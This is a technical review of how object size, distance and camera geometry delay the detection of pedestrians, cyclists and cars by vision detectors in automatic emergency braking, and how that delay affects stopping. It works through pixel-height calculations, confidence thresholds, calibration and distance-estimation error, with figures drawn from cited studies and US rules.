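# Detection delay by object size and distance in camera-based pedestrian, cyclist and car detection, and its effect on braking distance

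## From camera image to brake command

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. It depends on forward-facing sensors, very often a camera, and on a detector, a vision model that marks pedestrians, cyclists and cars in each image. Small or distant road users cover few pixels, and detectors tend to find them late. Detection delay is the time from an object's first appearance in view until the detector finds it or, in a stricter sense, until the system has enough detections to treat it as real. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

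Braking distance is the distance a car travels from the start of braking to standstill. Stopping distance also includes the distance it travels before braking starts. A late detection lengthens the stopping distance but doesn't change the braking distance, so the car has less road left in which to brake.

Detection delay matters widely because most new cars in the United States can brake automatically. In *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that 20 manufacturers now fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) that they sell there. The delay matters most to vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and anyone else without a vehicle body around them. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for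 Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that 6,272 pedestrians died in US motor vehicle crashes in 2019, 17% of all motor vehicle deaths. In this rule, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made pedestrian AEB compulsory.

In these cars, AEB assists a human driver. It warns first, then brakes if the driver has not braked or has braked too weakly. If AEB misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake, but a driverless car has no human driver as a backup and may not even have a brake pedal. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a US proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. However, a driverless car's software controls speed all the time, so it can slow slightly for an uncertain detection, whereas AEB normally does nothing until an emergency.

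### One frame, step by step

A frame starts with exposure, the few milliseconds in which the camera's sensor collects light, followed by readout, in which the sensor passes on its pixel values. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility that works with a camera image every 33 ms. If a pedestrian appears just after one exposure, the camera doesn't capture them until the next. Transferring and buffering the image add further delay, and can take longer than running the vision model. In the roadside warning system of *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), the camera side normally takes 50 to 100 ms, while detection, tracking and the decision to warn take 30 ms together.

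Delay also grows when images queue for the detector. In *R-TOD*, Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2020) timed YOLO v3, a widely used open-source detector, on a small Nvidia computer. The detector finished an image every 163 ms, but an average of 1,070 ms passed between an object appearing and the detector reporting it. The camera delivered images faster than the detector could process them, so a queue of four stayed full and each new image waited about four cycles. The processing stages then added slightly more than two cycles. Capturing an image only when the detector was ready cut the delay to 383 ms, and better timing of the stages cut it to 261 ms, with the same network and accuracy. The hardware is old and the exact delays are outdated, but a high frame rate still doesn't guarantee a short delay.

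Before detection, the computer usually shrinks the image to the size the network accepts. This saves time but loses detail, since halving the height of the image halves the height of everyone in it. The detector then returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score measures how strongly the network's output supports the presence of an object, but it is not necessarily a true probability. Of all the pedestrian boxes with a score of 0.6, the share that contain a real pedestrian may be well above or below 60%. The software then discards every box below a confidence threshold and merges duplicates around the same object. The threshold can remove a faint pedestrian that the network located correctly but gave a score of only 0.3, for example.

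The detector produces a separate set of boxes for each image. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object from one frame to the next, and the resulting track shows where the object is heading. The per-frame detection probability is the chance that the detector finds a given object in any one frame. The system counts the detections in each track and treats the object as real once there are enough, which is called confirmation.

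The system then determines the distance to the object and the closing speed, the rate at which that distance shrinks. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision (TTC). Radar measures both directly, lidar (ranging by laser) measures distance, and a camera-only system has to infer both from the image. AEB usually takes its TTC from radar data, according to *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021). The Sony Honda computer combines its cameras with a lidar and five radars. An extra sensor can detect an object that the camera has missed, but it can also add delay. In an earlier version of the Sony Honda computer, the step that merged the sensor data waited for all the sensors on a fixed 100 ms cycle, and one late branch could delay the whole chain by a full cycle.

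In *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of cars that also exchange radio messages, braking starts when both the distance to the predicted crash is no longer than the stopping distance and the time to collision (TTC) has fallen to a limit, for example 2 seconds. A milder stage precedes full braking. For pedestrians, *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) adds a forecast of where the person will walk and requires a collision probability above 0.5.

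Brake pressure then has to build up, and the same pedestrian simulation allows 200 ms for this. Under the US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), automatic braking begins only when the car is slowing at 0.15 g, or about 1.5 m/s².

Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 ms from camera shutter to planned path in a current car, within a budget of 350 ms. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.1 metres in 296 ms. Sensor capture and carrying out the manoeuvre have separate budgets.

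Some cars use an end-to-end network, which turns the image into a driving output without separate boxes, thresholds or tracks. The Sony Honda computer runs one alongside the step-by-step chain and normally drives by the network's output. Such a network has no visible confirmation step, but small objects remain difficult. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes input resolution as a direct trade-off between fine perception and quick response.

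### Three different delays

Computational latency is the time the hardware and software need to process one frame. A pedestrian's distance does not by itself change it much, because a typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, whatever is in it. Crowded streets do take longer to process, however. Jang and colleagues found that the final filtering takes longer when there are more objects, and *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported higher latency with closer and denser obstacles in a field study, with lidar as its worked example.

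A detector may have to wait for a distant object to appear large enough in the image. Its detection range for each class of object is the distance at which it finds that class with a stated reliability. Beyond that range, a faster computer hardly helps, because the object has to come closer first. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) counted the frames that pass before a detector first finds an object. Objects whose shorter side measured under 40 pixels took 11 to 16 frames on average, depending on the detector's settings, while objects of 100 pixels or more took about 6. At 30 frames a second, a 5-frame difference is 0.17 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. The clips come from a general video collection, not dashboard cameras, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact counts.

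After the first detection, the system waits for further detections to confirm the object. This wait is also longer for small objects, because they are less likely to be detected in each frame. Some networks introduce a similar delay by pooling information from earlier frames. When Mao and colleagues tested one such method, it raised the usual accuracy score from 0.642 to 0.675 but lengthened the average delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. In the example they plot, the method's confidence rose gradually, while the single-frame detector's fluctuated. Benchmarks that score each frame separately measure the gain in accuracy but not the added delay.

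### Why one weak detection is not enough

A car that braked at the first hint of a pedestrian would have the shortest possible delay. Lao and Sundaramoorthi (2019) state formally in *Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video* that, with no limit on false alarms (detections of objects that aren't there), the best rule is to declare a detection in the first frame. But a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one image in 10,000 produced a false pedestrian in the car's path, a car that braked for each would brake hard unnecessarily about eleven times an hour, and traffic behind could hit it. Waiting for more frames makes the evidence more reliable but increases the delay.

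Needless braking happens on real roads. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*, from the US trucking press, reports an investigation covering about 250,000 Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. The US standard for light vehicles includes two tests for needless braking. The car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying on the road in one test and through the gap between two stationary cars in the other. AEB must add less than 0.25 g of braking in both, which is a modest requirement. Land Line's *AEB mandate would ‘jeopardize’ truckers’ safety, OOIDA says* quotes US agencies as writing that two such tests in their proposal for heavy vehicles "establish only a baseline".

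The standard applies to most vehicles built from September 2029. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposes September 2031 instead and asks for data on false and unexpected braking. Manufacturers largely decide how to balance late braking against needless braking. In November 2024, NHTSA answered their petitions against the rule by saying that the standard does not dictate when the brakes engage, only that the car must not touch the test dummy.

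Even when the system is sure of a detection, braking at once is not always justified. A pedestrian who walks towards the kerb may stop there, and the earlier the brakes engage, the greater the chance that the danger would have passed by itself. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) warns that too high a TTC limit makes AEB hypersensitive. Some detection delay is therefore harmless, as long as the car can still brake by the last moment at which braking would avoid the crash. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) uses this moment to classify failures. If the system detects the other road user too late to brake by then, late detection is very likely the cause of the crash.

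### Approached from afar, or suddenly in view

If a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's pixel height in the image is 1,000 times its real height divided by its distance. The US pedestrian tests start at a time to collision (TTC) of 4 seconds, which at 50 km/h puts a standing pedestrian 56 metres away. At that distance, an adult of 1.75 m is about 31 pixels tall and a child of 1.15 m about 21. Two seconds later the distance has halved and their pixel heights have doubled, to about 63 and 41. The pedestrian is in view from the start, but the detector misses them until they appear large enough, so on an approach like this the delay depends on their size in the image.

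When a child steps out from behind a parked car, detection is limited at first by occlusion rather than size. In the US version of this test, a child mannequin walks at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars whose sides are at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the test car's path. The mannequin takes about 1.6 seconds to cover that distance, so a car at 50 km/h is roughly 22 metres away when the child comes into view. The child is already some 50 pixels tall, but the detector sees only part of the body for the first few frames. After that, the fixed delays matter most. If computation takes 0.3 seconds, as in the Sony Honda computer, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds, together they use nearly a third of the 1.6 seconds before any wait for confirmation.

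The gradual approach leaves more room for late detection at city speeds. With a TTC limit of 2 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h should begin braking when the child is 41 pixels tall, and the detector has had all the earlier frames to find the child. At 100 km/h, braking should begin 56 metres away, when the child is only 21 pixels tall.

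## How size and distance set the number of pixels

A child 56 metres from the camera is only 21 pixels tall because of simple geometry. The pinhole model treats a camera as a dark box with a tiny hole at the front and the sensor on the back wall. Light from a pedestrian's head and light from their feet cross in the hole and land on the sensor a short distance apart. The rays form one triangle outside the box and one inside it, with equal angles, so the ratio of height to distance is the same in both:

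h/f = H/d, and therefore h = fH/d

Here H is the pedestrian's real height, d the distance, h the height in pixels and f the focal length in pixels. Lens makers give the focal length in millimetres, and dividing it by the width of one pixel gives f. A camera with a 7.5 mm lens and pixels 0.0075 mm wide has an f of 1,000. In its image, a 1.75 m adult is 1,750/d pixels tall and a 1.15 m child is 1,150/d pixels tall, with d in metres.

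Width follows the same rule, so an object of real width W covers an area of f²HW/d² pixels. Pixel height is inversely proportional to distance, but area is inversely proportional to the square of distance. An adult 50 cm wide covers about 2,190 pixels at 20 metres and 88 at 100 metres, so at five times the distance the adult covers 1/25 as many pixels.

At a steady speed, pixel height is also inversely proportional to the time left before impact, so a detector that needs 60 pixels instead of 30 finds the adult at half the distance, with half the time left. At 50 km/h, the adult's height in the image grows by only about 11 pixels between 4 and 3 seconds before impact, but by 63 between 2 seconds and 1 second.

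### Near, medium and far pedestrians

In *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues used this formula to work out which pixel heights matter for a moving car. Much of the later reasoning about small pedestrians comes from their analysis. They recorded about ten hours of video from a car in Los Angeles and drew 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 pedestrians. The images were 640 × 480 pixels, and the camera's focal length, f, was about 1,000 pixels.

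Dollár and colleagues called pedestrians "near" if they were at least 80 pixels tall in the image, "medium" if they were between 30 and 80 pixels, and "far" if they were smaller. At 55 km/h, a car is 1.5 seconds from a 1.8-metre adult who appears 80 pixels tall, which may be too late to warn the driver. It is 4 seconds from an adult who appears 30 pixels tall, and the researchers considered smaller pedestrians less relevant. About 69% of their bounding boxes were medium, 16% near and 15% far. They concluded that a safety system has to detect pedestrians at medium scale.

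That conclusion depends on an adult's height and a city speed. At 55 km/h, a child 1.15 m tall reaches 30 pixels only 38 metres away, 2.5 seconds before impact, and reaches 80 pixels 0.9 seconds before impact. The far range also matters for adults on faster roads, because at 100 km/h an adult 30 pixels tall is 2.2 seconds away instead of 4. The 30-pixel boundary also partly reflects human eyesight, since the people drawing the boxes had trouble recognising smaller pedestrians.

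Suppose a detector finds pedestrians once they are 30 pixels tall. With an f of 1,000, it finds the 1.75 m adult at 58 metres and the child at 38 metres. A car at 50 km/h takes 1.4 seconds to cover the 20 metres between those points, so the detector finds the child that much later than an adult standing in the same place. In real detectors, the miss rate rises gradually as pedestrians get smaller in the image, with no sharp limit.

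### Pedestrians, cyclists and cars compared

Most of the dimensions compared here come from test-track dummies. AB Dynamics' *DRI Soft Pedestrian 360 Product Specification* (2026) gives shoulder widths of 500 mm for the adult dummy and 308 mm for the child. The child dummy is 1.154 m tall. *Meet the Dummies*, from the European car safety rating programme Euro NCAP, describes it as the size of an average seven-year-old. AB Dynamics' *DRI Soft Car 360 Product Specification* (2024) lists a dummy hatchback 1.71 m wide and 1.43 m high.

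From the side, a bicycle's length is its wheelbase plus one wheel diameter, or 1.89 m using the figures in AB Dynamics' *DRI Soft Bicycle 360 Product Specification* (2024). From behind, the rider is the widest part. The rider in the *CATS 4a target specification* from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has the build of an average man, so the adult dummy's shoulder width is also used as the cyclist's width. The cyclist's height of 1.80 m is an assumption.

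The table gives pixel height × pixel width for an f of 1,000, with the area of the box in brackets.

| Road user | Real height × width | At 20 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 1.75 × 0.50 m | 88 × 25 (2,190) | 35 × 10 (350) | 18 × 5 (88) |
| Child | 1.15 × 0.31 m | 58 × 16 (890) | 23 × 6 (140) | 12 × 3 (36) |
| Cyclist from behind | 1.80 × 0.50 m | 90 × 25 (2,250) | 36 × 10 (360) | 18 × 5 (90) |
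| Cyclist from the side | 1.80 × 1.89 m | 90 × 95 (8,510) | 36 × 38 (1,360) | 18 × 19 (340) |
| Car from behind | 1.43 × 1.71 m | 72 × 86 (6,110) | 29 × 34 (980) | 14 × 17 (240) |

An adult is taller than a car but much narrower, so height alone is misleading. At 50 metres, the adult's box is 6 pixels taller than the car's but has little more than a third of its area. If a detector needed only a height of 30 pixels, it would find the adult at 58 metres and the car at 48 metres. If it instead needed an area of 257 pixels, which the adult covers at 58 metres, it would find the car at about 97 metres.

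The child is smaller than the adult on both measures, and at 50 metres covers as many pixels as an adult at 78 metres. A cyclist crossing the road covers almost four times the area of one riding ahead in the same lane, who looks about the same size as a pedestrian.

The narrowest realistic box for an adult facing the camera is as wide as the shoulders. Arms and legs in mid-stride widen it, and the typical box in the Los Angeles video was 0.41 times as wide as it was tall. At that ratio, the adult at 50 metres covers about 500 pixels instead of 350, which is still half the car's area. Dollár and colleagues defined their three ranges by height because a pedestrian's width changes with every step while the height stays nearly constant.

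### Resolution means little without field of view

A pedestrian's height in pixels depends on the camera's field of view as well as its resolution, because a wide lens spreads the same pixels over more of the scene. For a pinhole camera, the focal length in pixels, f, is half the image width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the horizontal field of view. An image 3,840 pixels wide has an f of about 1,100 if it covers 120 degrees and about 7,200 if it covers 30 degrees. An adult 50 metres away is 39 pixels tall in the wide image and about 250 pixels tall in the narrow one.

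The Los Angeles camera had 0.3 million pixels. A modern camera with 8 million pixels spread across 120 degrees shows a pedestrian only about a tenth taller, measured in pixels. Most of the extra pixels widen the view, which a car also needs. Ten metres ahead, a 120-degree view is 35 metres wide, while a telephoto camera's 30-degree view is just over 5 metres wide and would miss a child on the pavement who is about to step out. A telephoto camera can therefore supplement a wide one but not replace it.

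Real wide-angle lenses often depart from the pinhole model. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes a front camera with 3,848 × 2,168 pixels, a field of view of 120 by 67 degrees and a fisheye lens. This gives about 32 pixels per degree in both directions, which suggests that the lens spreads its pixels almost evenly over the angle. A pinhole image has more of its pixels towards the edges. With an even spread, f near the centre of the image is about 1,840 instead of 1,100, and the adult at 50 metres is 64 pixels tall instead of 39. Using the pinhole formula to calculate f from the total field of view can therefore seriously underestimate a fisheye camera's resolution straight ahead.

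Thermal cameras, which form an image from body heat, follow the same geometry. In *LYNRED Mobility Dataset*, Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026) used two 640 × 480 pixel thermal sensors, one with a 42-degree view and the other with a 30-degree view. They calculated objects' heights in pixels at 50 metres, which they take as the minimum detection distance for a car at 100 km/h whose brakes respond almost instantly. Stopping within 50 metres from that speed requires braking at about 7.7 m/s² from the moment of detection.

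At the same resolution, a 1.75 m adult is 28.8 pixels tall on the wider sensor and 40.8 on the narrower one, over 40% more. The study's 1.00 m child is 16.5 pixels tall on the wider sensor and 23.3 on the narrower one. A 1.15 m child would be 19 and 27 pixels tall, still below the 30-pixel mark on both. More than 35% of the unobstructed people labelled in the study's test images are at most 29 pixels tall.

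Shrinking the image before detection lowers f by the same factor. Reducing the 120-degree image from 3,840 to 1,280 pixels wide lowers f from about 1,100 to 370. The adult then reaches 30 pixels at 22 metres instead of 65, a distance the car covers in 1.6 seconds at 50 km/h. Cropping removes the edges of the scene but leaves f unchanged, so people stay the same size in pixels. Tiling preserves their size in the same way, by running the detector on several full-resolution crops.

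Enlarging an image raises f but adds no detail. *MonoLoco* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) doubled the size of its street images because its pose detector was trained on people at least 32 pixels in size. Enlargement can help a network that was not trained on smaller people, but a face that covered two pixels in the original still contains only two pixels of information. A fair comparison of two systems therefore needs f for both the image the camera recorded and the image that reaches the network.

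### Few pixels also make distance uncertain

A camera-only system can estimate distance by rearranging the pinhole formula to d = fH/h. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that many current single-camera methods still use this relation. The system measures h from the detector's box but has to estimate H, and an error in either causes an error in the distance.

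A one-pixel error in the height of the box changes the estimated distance by about d²/(fH), the slope of the distance formula, so the error grows with the square of distance. For the adult and an f of 1,000, the error is 0.2 metres at a distance of 20 metres, 1.4 metres at 50 and 5.7 metres at 100. For the child, it is 0.3, 2.2 and 8.7 metres at the same distances.

These errors affect speed estimates even more. If the box around an adult 50 metres away changes size by one pixel between two frames, the estimated distance jumps by 1.4 metres. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves only 0.46 metres in that time. The software has to average over many frames to estimate the closing speed, which takes time. Stein, Mano and Shashua, in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, derived limits of this kind on the accuracy of distance and closing speed estimates for adaptive cruise control,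 which keeps a set gap to the car ahead.

Nguyen, Rahman and Morris (2022), in *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks*, saw the effect in a car with a webcam on its roof rack. With the car stationary, they estimated the distance to a pedestrian who stopped at five points from 5 to 25 metres away, and the estimates were noisier at longer distances. In a braking test from 29 km/h, the brakes engaged and released in rapid succession. The car stopped about 4 metres from the pedestrian instead of the planned 5, and they thought the noisy distance estimates were the likely cause. Their prototype didn't smooth the estimates over time, which a production system would normally do.

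#### A child mistaken for an adult

Averaging over frames can't correct a wrong assumption about the person's height. If the software assumes the same height for everyone, the error in estimated distance is d × |1 − assumed height/true height|, where d is the true distance, as Bertoni and colleagues derive from similar triangles. Among adults, *Perceiving Humans* (2020) puts the average error from differences in height at about 1 metre for a pedestrian 20 metres away, or 5%. Small errors in height still matter at long range. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2023) found in *GUPNet++* that an error of 0.1 m in the assumed height could shift the estimated distance by as much as 4 metres, which is the shift the formula gives for a car 1.5 m high at 60 metres.

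The error is much larger for a child. Software that mistakes a 1.15 m child for a 1.75 m adult overestimates the distance by 52%. A child at 38 m and an adult at 58 m are both 30 pixels tall, so the network cannot tell them apart by pixel height alone. It has to recognise the child from body proportions or surroundings, which is difficult with so few pixels.

The mistake can delay braking even after the detector has found the child. At 50 km/h, a child 28 metres away is 2 seconds from impact, but the software estimates the distance as 42 metres. If it divides that distance by the car's own speed, it gets a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. With a TTC limit of 2 seconds, the car would start braking when the child is actually 18 metres away, 1.3 seconds before impact.

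Software can avoid this by calculating TTC as the box's height in pixels divided by the number of pixels it gains per second. The person's real height cancels out, so the result for the child is the correct 2 seconds. But at 30 frames a second, the child's box grows by only 0.7 pixels per frame 2 seconds before impact, and by less than 0.2 pixels per frame 4 seconds before. A one-pixel flicker easily hides this growth, so this method too needs many frames at long range.

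#### Other ways to measure distance with cameras

Two side-by-side cameras can measure a person's distance even when the person's height is unknown. The distance is calculated from the gap between the cameras and the shift in the person's position between the two images. *MonStereo* (Bertoni, Kreiss and colleagues, 2020) gives the distance error as d²/(fb) for each pixel of error in the shift, where b is the gap. This is the single-camera formula with the gap in place of the person's height. The gap is usually smaller than the height, so each pixel of error changes the distance estimate by more. With the cameras of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, a one-pixel error at 40 metres changes the estimate by 4.5 metres.

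MonStereo combines both methods, and its training includes artificial examples of people from 1.2 to 2 metres tall so that the network doesn't rely on average height. A child 1.15 metres tall is just below this range. For pedestrians 30 to 50 metres away, MonStereo's average error was 1.6 metres, compared with 4.0 metres for a version trained as a standard two-camera method.

A single camera can also estimate distance from the point where a person's feet touch the road. If the camera sits 1.3 metres above a flat road, the feet of anyone 50 metres away appear 26 pixels below the horizon, whatever the person's height. At that distance, an error of one pixel changes the estimate by 1.9 metres. The method needs an accurate horizon. If the car's nose dips by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate shifts by more than 3 metres. The feet must also be visible, and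 in the Los Angeles video, objects most often hid the lower part of the body, particularly the feet. The method is therefore least dependable for a child behind a parked car.

For cars, the pinhole formula has a further bias. Zhang and colleagues show that it gives the distance to an object's nearest surface, not its centre. For the 4.02-metre hatchback dummy seen from behind, the difference is about 2 metres. Benchmarks that score the position of the centre count this as an error, but it is harmless for braking because a following car would hit the rear bumper.

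## Why small objects get low confidence, and how far away each road user is found

Software can estimate the distance to a child only after the detector has found the child, and the network's first layers already put small objects at a disadvantage. Most detectors begin with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and records how well each patch matches each filter. This produces a feature map, a grid whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing one region of the image. Every few layers, the network halves the grid's width and height. After three halvings a cell stands for 8 × 8 pixels, after four for 16 × 16 and after five for 32 × 32. Many detectors predict their boxes from maps at these three scales.

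An object 16 pixels tall is two cells tall on the map reduced by a factor of 8, one cell tall at a factor of 16 and half a cell tall at 32. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 1.15 m child at 56 metres covers an area of about 113 pixels. A cell at a factor of 32 covers 1,024 pixels, so the child fills 11% of it and the road or a parked car fills the rest. Even at a factor of 8, the child is less than one cell wide.

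The reduction saves computation and lets each cell draw on a wider area, so later layers can respond to a leg or a wheel, where earlier layers respond only to edges. But in the layers that can recognise a leg, a distant pedestrian's legs have already merged with the background.

Detector designs have changed partly to reduce this trade-off. *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of YOLO as weak on small objects and groups, because it used a single coarse grid and several people could fall into one cell. YOLOv3 predicts from three feature maps, and a version of SSD, another fast detector, predicts from seven. Faster R-CNN, a slower design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, originally took its features from the last map regardless of the object's size.

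Even an ideal detector would give a lower score to a pedestrian who covers few pixels. Suppose one candidate patch in 1,000 contains a pedestrian. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular patch contains one are the starting odds of 1 to 999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the pattern in the patch is if it shows a pedestrian than if it shows background. A nearby pedestrian with a visible head, arms and shoes might have a ratio of 100,000, which gives a probability of 99%. An upright smudge that could also be a post might have a ratio of 100, which gives 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a low score for a distant child can accurately reflect weak evidence.

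Small objects can get low confidence even when the image contains enough information to recognise them, because the detector fails to use it. Dollár and colleagues found that people recognised pedestrians between 30 and 80 pixels tall quite well, while most of the detectors of 2011 did poorly at that size.

One reason small objects get low confidence is the training data. Small pedestrians are hard to label consistently. In the thermal images of Arbez and colleagues, annotators first marked objects as small as 4 pixels tall, but only in part of the dataset. This made evaluation unreliable, so the standard labels leave out every box under 10 pixels. If a training set leaves distant people unlabelled, the network learns to treat them as background and give such shapes a low score. Some datasets reduce this problem with ignore regions, areas where a detection counts neither for nor against the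 detector. EuroCity Persons has more than 95,000 of them.

### What a one-pixel error does to a small box

Benchmarks count a predicted box as a detection only if it overlaps sufficiently with the box that an annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and the usual minimum is 0.5. If the predicted box has the right size but sits s pixels too far to one side, and both boxes are w pixels wide, then

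IoU = (w − s)/(w + s)

At 50 metres, the child's box is 6 pixels wide and 23 tall. A sideways error of one pixel gives an IoU of 5/7, or 0.71, and an error of two pixels gives 4/8, or exactly 0.5. If the box is two pixels off sideways and one pixel too low, the IoU falls to 0.47, and the benchmark records both a missed child and a false alarm. The car at the same distance is 34 pixels wide, so a two-pixel sideways error still leaves an IoU of 0.89.

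Stricter scoring widens the difference between the child and the car. Scores on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, average the results over ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. With a one-pixel sideways error, the child's box passes five of the ten and the car's passes nine.

Some of these failures are harmless for a warning or braking system. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for warning people on foot about obstacles, argues that a box triggers the alert even if it is imprecise. Benchmark scores count such boxes as failures, so they exaggerate how often small objects go entirely unnoticed. But precision still matters for a car, because a camera-only system may calculate distance from the box's height.

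Overlap also affects the scores. During training, many detectors treat a candidate box as a correct example only if it overlaps the labelled box by at least a set amount. Fewer candidates qualify for a small object, so the network gets fewer examples where a high score is correct. The software that merges duplicate boxes also relies on overlap, and it may leave two boxes around one distant child because they overlap too little.

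### From score to decision

How many road users a detector misses depends heavily on its confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by running eight detectors at four thresholds on EuroCity Persons images from 31 cities. They counted 194,909 pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall. The table gives the share of these pedestrians missed for each of five of the detectors.

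| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of the pedestrians with no confidence threshold and 51.3% with a threshold of 0.75. For almost half of the pedestrians, the network produced a matching box but scored it below 0.75. Some of those boxes probably matched by chance, since a detector without a threshold produces boxes all over the image. Even so, a large share of the misses at 0.75 came from the threshold rather than a failure to locate the person.

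The effect of the threshold also varies between networks. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points for MGAN and 11.5 for YOLOv12-S. Extra training on street images lowered YOLOv12-S's miss rate from 5.9% to 3.4% at threshold 0, but raised it from 19.8% to 22.9% at 0.25. The retrained network located more pedestrians but gave more of them scores under 0.25.

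A lower threshold would detect many of these people but also cause more false alarms, which the study did not count. Braun and colleagues, three of whom worked at the carmaker Daimler, wrote in 2019 that driver assistance could accept a correct detection rate of about 90% as long as the false alarm rate was essentially zero.

#### Why a score of 0.4 need not mean a 40% chance

A detector is calibrated if P(object | score = s) = s for every score s. For example, 40% of all boxes with a score of 0.4 should contain the object. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Almost every cell of a feature map is empty, so designers often give more weight to the few cells that contain objects, which shifts the scores. A different camera, city or season also changes how often boxes with a given score contain the object.

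A detector can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated for small objects. Suppose it gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.4, and half of them are large and half small. If 300 of the large boxes and 100 of the small ones contain a pedestrian, then 400 of the 1,000 are correct and the detector appears perfectly calibrated. Yet a large box with that score has a 60% chance of being correct, and a small one only 20%. The scores could equally be too low for small boxes, and a fixed threshold would then discard small pedestrians whose true probability was above it.

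In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) give a practical reason not to read confidence scores as probabilities. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, each from different random starting values. For each detector, they found the highest confidence threshold at which it missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. This threshold varied greatly between runs of the same design, so engineers would have to reset it after each training run.

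Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one nearby pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. When thresholds were set to catch as many pedestrians as possible, even the detector with the fewest "ghost detections" (boxes unrelated to any pedestrian) produced 0.48 per image, or about 14 a second at 30 frames a second. The study did not measure what share of boxes were correct at each score, so it does not show whether small pedestrians' scores are too low or too high.

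### Size bands converted to metres

Published results usually group objects by their size in the image rather than by their distance. Most studies use COCO's three bands, in which small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, large ones cover more than 96 × 96, and medium ones fall in between. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* instead plots recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, as a continuous curve against box area.

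The table converts the bands to distances, using a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the dummy-based dimensions given earlier. These distances are calculated from geometry and are not measured detection ranges.

| Road user | Large within | Medium | Small beyond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 10 m | 10–29 m | 29 m |
| Child | 6 m | 6–19 m | 19 m |
| Cyclist from behind | 10 m | 10–30 m | 30 m |
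| Cyclist from the side | 19 m | 19–58 m | 58 m |
| Car from behind | 16 m | 16–49 m | 49 m |

For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a child in its path remains a small object until 1.3 seconds before impact, and a stationary car until 3.5 seconds before.

### Pedestrians

The 16 detectors that Dollár and colleagues tested in 2011 were suited to people at least 80 pixels tall, which at a focal length of 1,000 pixels means an adult within 22 metres. The researchers called the results at low resolution disappointing. The EuroCity Persons dataset is closer to what modern cars record, with 47,300 images from a two-megapixel automotive camera and more than 238,000 labelled people. In describing it, Braun and colleagues note that the standard test on the Los Angeles images counts only pedestrians who are over 50 pixels tall and not partly hidden. At the same focal length, this excludes an adult beyond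 35 metres and a child beyond 23, so the best-known scores leave out the people whom a car is likely to detect late.

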